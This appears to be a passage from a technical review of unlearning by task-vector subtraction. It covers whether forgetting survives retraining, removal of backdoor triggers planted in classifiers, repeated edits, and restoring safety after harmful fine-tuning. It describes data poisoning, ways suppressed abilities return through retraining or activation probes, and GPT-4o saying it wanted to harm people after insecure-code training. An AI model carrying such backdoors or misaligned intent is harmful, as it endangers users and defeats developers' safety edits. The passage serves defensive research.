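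Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training data activate the input to that weight. An edit to weights whose inputs are active on the target data but not on other data should therefore survive later training on that other data. The neural tangent kernel leads to the same conclusion. If the kernel values between control and target inputs are small, training on the controls hardly changes the target's outputs, so it does little to remove the skill or bring it back.

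After a well-disentangled subtraction, the target behavior might therefore stay removed through fine-tuning on unrelated tasks but return quickly with fine-tuning on the target itself. Where subtraction has damaged other skills, as it did in most of the robot experiments, repairing those skills could also bring the target back. The robot relearning test used the target skill itself, so it doesn't address either possibility.

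For other unlearning methods, how well the forgetting survives retraining does depend on the data used. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods, none of them negation. Methods that push a model's predictions away from the original's generally held up better under retraining on the forgotten subject, while those that disrupt internal representations held up better under fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A single recovery test could therefore make either kind of unlearning look more permanent than it is.

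### Cases where forgetting lasts

Retraining does not always recover removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birth dates and then removed them. With two of the three removal methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that never learned the dates still answers up to 31% of the questions correctly after the same retraining, mostly by guessing, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pre-training.

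This matters for negation because some of its targets were learned in pre-training and others in fine-tuning. CLIP learned to recognize digits in pre-training, but the robot learned to open the drawer in fine-tuning, which is also when the benchmarks' language models memorized their documents. Lasting forgetting on those benchmarks therefore wouldn't show that subtraction can erase an ability from pre-training. The robot's quick recovery suggests that a fine-tuned skill isn't always easy to erase either.

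Chen and colleagues built a method that makes forgetting last longer by zeroing weights that matter for the target but matter less for everything else. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, using questions about invented authors. The table shows extraction strength, which measures how much of a memorized answer the model can reproduce, and general utility, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

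| Model | Extraction before retraining | After retraining on kept data | After retraining on kept and forgotten data | Utility before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Selective zeroing | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

The model that never saw these authors barely improved even when its retraining data included them, and a model whose knowledge has been erased should behave the same way. RMU looked successful at first, but most of the material returned. Selective zeroing stayed close to the model that never saw the authors throughout, but it reduced the model's utility by about a third. A milder version kept utility at 0.494, but extraction then rose from 0.099 to 0.201.

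The method also produced a lasting drop in cybersecurity knowledge that a larger model had learned in pre-training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and was 41.7% after retraining on other data. But guessing among four options would give only 25%, so much of the knowledge was probably never removed. The edit also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 12 points.

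Deeb and Roger accept that suppression may be enough for safety if it makes information hard enough to reach. But they object that this difficulty is hard to measure and that developers tend to overestimate it. A suppressed skill can also return without anyone trying to recover it, as happened with the forgotten airplanes when the classifiers were trained only on the retained images.

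## Subtraction as a way to remove unsafe behavior

Suppressing a behavior may still be worthwhile even if a little retraining brings it back, depending on who can retrain the model. Several recent studies start with a model that has learned something harmful or unwanted and use subtraction to repair it. These studies are a better test of subtraction's practical value than benchmarks that make a model forget traffic signs.

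### Undoing corrupted training data

In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) repair image classifiers trained on two kinds of faulty data. In the first, label noise, some images are labeled with the wrong class. In the second, a planted trigger, an attacker adds a small white patch to some images and gives them all the same label, so the trained model outputs that label whenever the patch appears.

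The method assumes that the owner no longer has the training data but knows what kind of fault it contained. The owner collects a small stand-in set and corrupts every image with that kind of fault. Fine-tuning the faulty model on this set strengthens the fault, and subtracting the resulting task vector should weaken it. On CIFAR-10, the stand-in set had about 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set.

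Mozafari and colleagues choose α using rules that need no correctly labeled images. For triggers, they choose the smallest α at which the model still gives the attacker's answer on at most 1% of the stand-in images. Label noise has no single wrong answer to count, so they choose the α at which the model most often predicts the same class for images it encodes similarly, with a penalty for models that predict only a few classes.

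The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16. The trigger score is accuracy on clean images multiplied by the fraction of triggered images on which the attack fails, averaged over two datasets and three amounts of poisoned data.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, 60% of labels wrong | Trigger score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the faulty data | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Random vector subtracted | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 94.2 | 0.0 |
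| Task vector subtracted | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| Trained without the faulty images | 98.4 | 94.5 |

Subtraction recovers 86% of the accuracy lost to label noise in this case, and it removes the triggers almost completely. When 10% of CIFAR-100's training images contained triggers, for example, subtraction cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.6%. Subtracting a random vector with the same length in each layer left the success rate at 100%.

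Fine-tuning on clean images works slightly better against this much label noise, but someone has to label those images correctly. It does nothing against triggers, because clean images don't contain the patch, so training on them has little effect on how the model responds to it.

The trigger result is also a partial exception to the rule that subtraction works poorly on a behavior the model already shows strongly. The attack already succeeded every time before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning couldn't raise its success rate. It could still widen the margin between the attacker's class and the others, and the search allowed values of α up to 4.

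The repair works much less well on networks without pre-training. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, subtraction raised accuracy only from 60.0% to 65.8%, compared with 87.4% for a model trained without the mislabeled images. The random vector lowered accuracy to 9.9%. This fits the earlier evidence that pre-training separates one task's effects from another's.

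Subtraction also works better when the fault is known precisely. Mozafari and colleagues tested it on a collection of clothing photographs whose labels contain real mistakes in an unknown pattern. They built the stand-in set with random mistakes, and subtraction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on clean images raised it to 71.6%.

### Subtracting only part of an update

A stand-in set can contain only examples of the fault, whereas a fine-tuning run often teaches wanted and unwanted things together. In *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers taught a language model facts through a low-rank adapter and then tried to remove some of them. After they subtracted the whole adapter from Llama 3.2-3B, the model failed on 99.8% of the questions about facts it was meant to forget, but it also answered only 0.4% of the questions about facts it was meant to keep,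 probably because the adapter held both sets. The researchers tested only α = 1, so a smaller subtraction might have done less damage.

Their own method uses gradient ascent, subtracts selected parts of the adapter and repairs the model by training it on data to be kept. The model then failed on 77.4% of the questions it was meant to forget and answered 71.6% of those it was meant to keep.

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) calculates which part of an existing update to subtract. Suppose a model was fine-tuned on 100 classes and we want to remove five of them. In each layer, the method finds a few directions along which the layer's inputs vary for the five classes, and does the same for the other 95. It then looks for a component of the update that accounts for the model's response to the five classes but has little effect on the rest.

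If σ is the cosine of the angle between a direction for the unwanted classes and the directions for the others, the exact solution keeps this fraction of the update along it:

1 / (1 + γ + λσ²)

Here λ penalizes effects on the other classes and γ penalizes the overall size of the edit. With λ = 5 and γ = 0.5, which Tang and colleagues used for pre-trained models on CIFAR-100, a direction that only the unwanted classes use keeps 67% of its size, while one that the other classes fully share keeps 15%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers stop the calculation early. The method then multiplies the result by α and subtracts it.

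The next table compares Unmerge with plain negation on a pre-trained ResNet-50. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three groups of five classes, and the Tiny ImageNet figures are for ten classes of dogs and cats. Each Unmerge figure comes from the best of three versions, but all three beat plain negation on the paper's combined score on both datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-100: removed classes | Kept classes | New images | Tiny ImageNet: removed classes | Kept classes | New images |
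|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 74.5 |
| Plain negation | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.3 | 89.7 | 62.6 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 64.3 |
| Unmerge | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 73.6 |

Plain negation removes the unwanted classes but lowers the score on new images by 8 to 12 points, while Unmerge lowers it by about one. Tang and colleagues also searched for good settings for negation, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They attribute the gap to overlap, because a vector from fine-tuning on the unwanted classes also moves the model along directions it uses for the other classes.

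Unmerge can remove only what the examples have in common. When Tang and colleagues used it to make a model forget half the training images of five kinds of tree, accuracy on that half fell to 72%, close to the 71% of a model retrained without them. But accuracy on the other half also fell to 72%, while the retrained model scored 99.9% there. This is a serious flaw for deleting individual records but mostly an advantage for removing unsafe behavior, since the aim is to remove the behavior in general and not just the collected examples.

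### Repeated removal requests

Developers rarely find every problem at once, so a deployed model may need many edits. Repeated subtraction can severely damage a model, as it did the robot policy that failed at every skill after three subtractions. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* tested five successive requests on the small language model Phi-1.5, each to remove knowledge of four invented authors. With plain subtraction, the model's utility score fell from 0.524 to 0.483 after the first request and to 0.296 after the fifth.

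The paper gives two reasons. The first is that the damage from each edit adds up. The second is that removing the earlier authors also partly removes the later ones, because the training texts about them are so similar, so subtracting the later authors at full strength goes further than necessary.

Its method, ALKN, trains each vector toward softer targets when the model has already partly forgotten the material. It also directs each request's changes toward weights that earlier requests did not change. ALKN kept utility at 0.453 after five requests, with a similar amount of forgetting.

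Removed knowledge can also come back. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed five ImageNet classes from CLIP ViT-B/32 one after another. They made each vector from the original model and, for each removal, combined all the vectors up to that point into a single edit. With simple averaging, accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to 0%, but rose to 4% after the fourth removal and 16% after the fifth.

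They attribute the problem to conflicts between requests, since one vector may raise a weight that another lowers. CATA keeps only the largest 30% of each vector's entries. For each weight, it then chooses a sign by vote and averages only the entries that have that sign. With this method, the first class stayed at 0% throughout.

Conflict may not be the whole explanation, because simple averaging also dilutes every request. Suppose only the first vector has an entry for some weight, with a value of 1. After five requests, the simple average is 0.2, while CATA's average is still 1 because it counts only the vectors that have an entry there. CATA is therefore a stronger edit, and it does more damage to other classes. It lowered accuracy on them from 59.4% to 54.3%, while simple averaging lowered it to 57.8%. A fair test would increase α for the simple average until both methods did equal damage.

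CATA doesn't always keep removed classes from returning either. On ViT-L/14, accuracy on the fourth class was 0% after its removal but rose to 8% after the next request, so it makes sense to retest all the earlier edits after each new one.

### Ordinary use with closed weights

When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users can only send inputs and read outputs. Suppressing a behavior can be enough in this case, if it stays suppressed on the inputs users send. The relearning results matter little because users can't retrain the model. Keeping the related knowledge in the model can even help. For example, a chat model that can recognize abuse is better able to decline requests for it.

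Whether subtraction has removed an unsafe behavior depends on how often the behavior appears after the edit, especially on new inputs. After the edit, the robot failed to open the drawer even from new starting positions and with reworded instructions, but Zhang and colleagues' edited chat model still gave some toxic replies. Even a low rate matters at scale, because a model that fails once in 1,000 requests will fail about 1,000 times in a million.

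Those experiments also used fixed sets of prompts. Someone who wants the behavior can try many wordings and keep the ones that work, so a low failure rate on a fixed set is only initial evidence of safety. For a serious hazard, combining subtraction with filters and monitoring would be sensible.

### Later fine-tuning by the owner

Owners often fine-tune a model again after editing it, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights aren't public. The behavior then has to stay suppressed through training that nobody intended as an attack.

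Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested this on five chat models in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). They edited the weights so that the models' internal activations no longer moved along a direction associated with one behavior, which is different from subtracting a task vector. They then fine-tuned the models on a general collection of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of which showed the suppressed behavior.

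On average, this fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on behavior but reversed only about 0.4% of the edit itself, so the models were producing the behavior in another way. A developer therefore can't confirm that a suppression still works by checking that the edited weights are still in place. A different training method, with data that pushed against the edit less often, undid only 2% of the effect.

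Negation might be more or less durable than this edit. But in the two studies of other unlearning methods, forgotten airplanes and news articles also returned after unrelated training. The owner should therefore repeat the original tests after every round of fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector again takes little compute, although a vector made for an earlier version of the model may be less precise.

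Fine-tuning can also introduce unsafe behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) discusses the best-known case, in which training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it say that it wanted to harm people when asked unrelated questions. In that paper's own experiments, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided the problem in 71% of cases and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Early stopping is the simplest remedy when the owner still controls the training run.

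More training afterwards doesn't always repair the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that a round of training on harmless replies lowered a model's misalignment score only from 70.7 to 40.8. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, finds that light fine-tuning easily reverses the kind of misalignment it studied.

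Weight arithmetic is another option. *LSSF* (2026) starts from a safe model, fine-tunes a copy on harmful data and takes the difference θsafe − θunsafe as a safety vector. Adding it to a model that has lost its safety training is negation under another name, because

θ + (θsafe − θunsafe) = θ − (θunsafe − θsafe)

and the last bracket is the task vector for harmful behavior. *LSSF* separates this vector into a low-rank part that moves the model away from safety and a remainder that impairs general ability, and uses only the first. *EnchTable* (2025) tries to keep the vector clean from the start by using neural tangent kernel theory to constrain the harmful fine-tuning.

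These repairs are plausible because fine-tuning may suppress safe behavior without erasing it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared how the loss changes around a Llama 3 chat model's weights before and after fine-tuning. By its measure, the pattern differed by 20.37% on general text but only 1.46% on harmful content. Suppressed behavior returns easily, which is a weakness when the behavior is harmful but would help an owner restore safe behavior that fine-tuning had only suppressed.

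A fixed subtraction still has to be chosen without knowing how far later training will move the model. *TRACE* (2026) addresses this by simulating the fine-tuning, including the harmful data, and training a safety patch against the damaged model at each stage. This takes far more compute than a subtraction, but it prepares the patch for damage of different strengths.

### Release of the weights

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so suppressing a dangerous ability is not enough to stop a determined person from recovering it. The robot regained its lost skill after brief retraining. Glass and colleagues say that deliberate fine-tuning is known to easily remove the safety training of open models.

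People with the weights can also read the model's internal activations. Tang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on those activations and found that it could still identify the removed classes after every approximate unlearning method they tested. They also found that blocking those classes in the unedited model's output matched retraining on their accuracy score and on a test of whether an image was in the training data. Good scores on such tests therefore can't show that a release is safe, since anyone with the weights could remove the block.

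Anyone who has the task vector can add it back, so a developer who releases the edited model would have to keep both the vector and the original weights private. If the original model is already public, the edit doesn't protect against people who choose to use that version instead.

Subtraction can still reduce accidental harm from a released model, such as insults in reply to ordinary questions, because most users will run the model without modifying it. But for a dangerous ability, the developer would need evidence that subtraction had erased it, and no experiment has provided that evidence.

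### What an edit needs

An edit needs examples that bring out the behavior, both to make the vector and to check the result. The check should include examples that weren't used to train the vector, because the edit may work only on inputs like the training examples. The repair of corrupted classifiers shows that the examples can be few and artificial, as long as they reproduce the fault accurately.

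The vector should capture the behavior and little else. One way to achieve this is to train the toxic copy from a model that already follows instructions. Another is to remove what the vector shares with other tasks.

The controls should include tasks close to the target as well as general ones, and the developer should report the worst result along with the average. In the trigger experiment, for example, every image in the stand-in set had the attacker's class as its label, so fine-tuning might also have taught the model to choose that class for any image. Subtraction would then make the model avoid the class even when it was correct. On CIFAR-100, losing one class entirely would lower average accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the developer couldn't rule out this problem from the average alone.

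Someone has to identify a behavior before it can be subtracted. Without examples of it, there is nothing to fine-tune on, no way to choose α and no way to tell whether the edit worked. A planted trigger can go unnoticed because a poisoned classifier can still be highly accurate on clean images. Fine-tuning can also introduce unexpected behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that even harmless training data made GPT-4o's answers mildly misaligned within 5 to 10 steps, and a developer who tested only the intended task could miss the change.

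If a model's owner suspects a particular fine-tuning run but doesn't know what went wrong, subtracting the whole update restores the earlier model. This removes the unknown behavior along with everything useful the model learned in the run. It doesn't remove behaviors the model had before the run.

### Reasons to use it anyway

Subtraction is a fast way to remove a known behavior. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, plain negation took about 4 seconds, including fine-tuning, compared with 24 for a gradient method and 110 for retraining with random labels. The edit is also easy to adjust or reverse, whereas undoing gradient ascent requires a saved copy of the weights.

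Subtraction also needs no retained data when the developer makes the edit, although measuring collateral damage still requires control tasks. Unmerge, ALKN and the repair stage in *MAAT* all need retained data to protect other abilities. The comparison with Unmerge suggests that suitable data are worth using when they are available. Plain subtraction makes most sense when no such data are available, or when a developer needs a temporary fix while preparing a better one.
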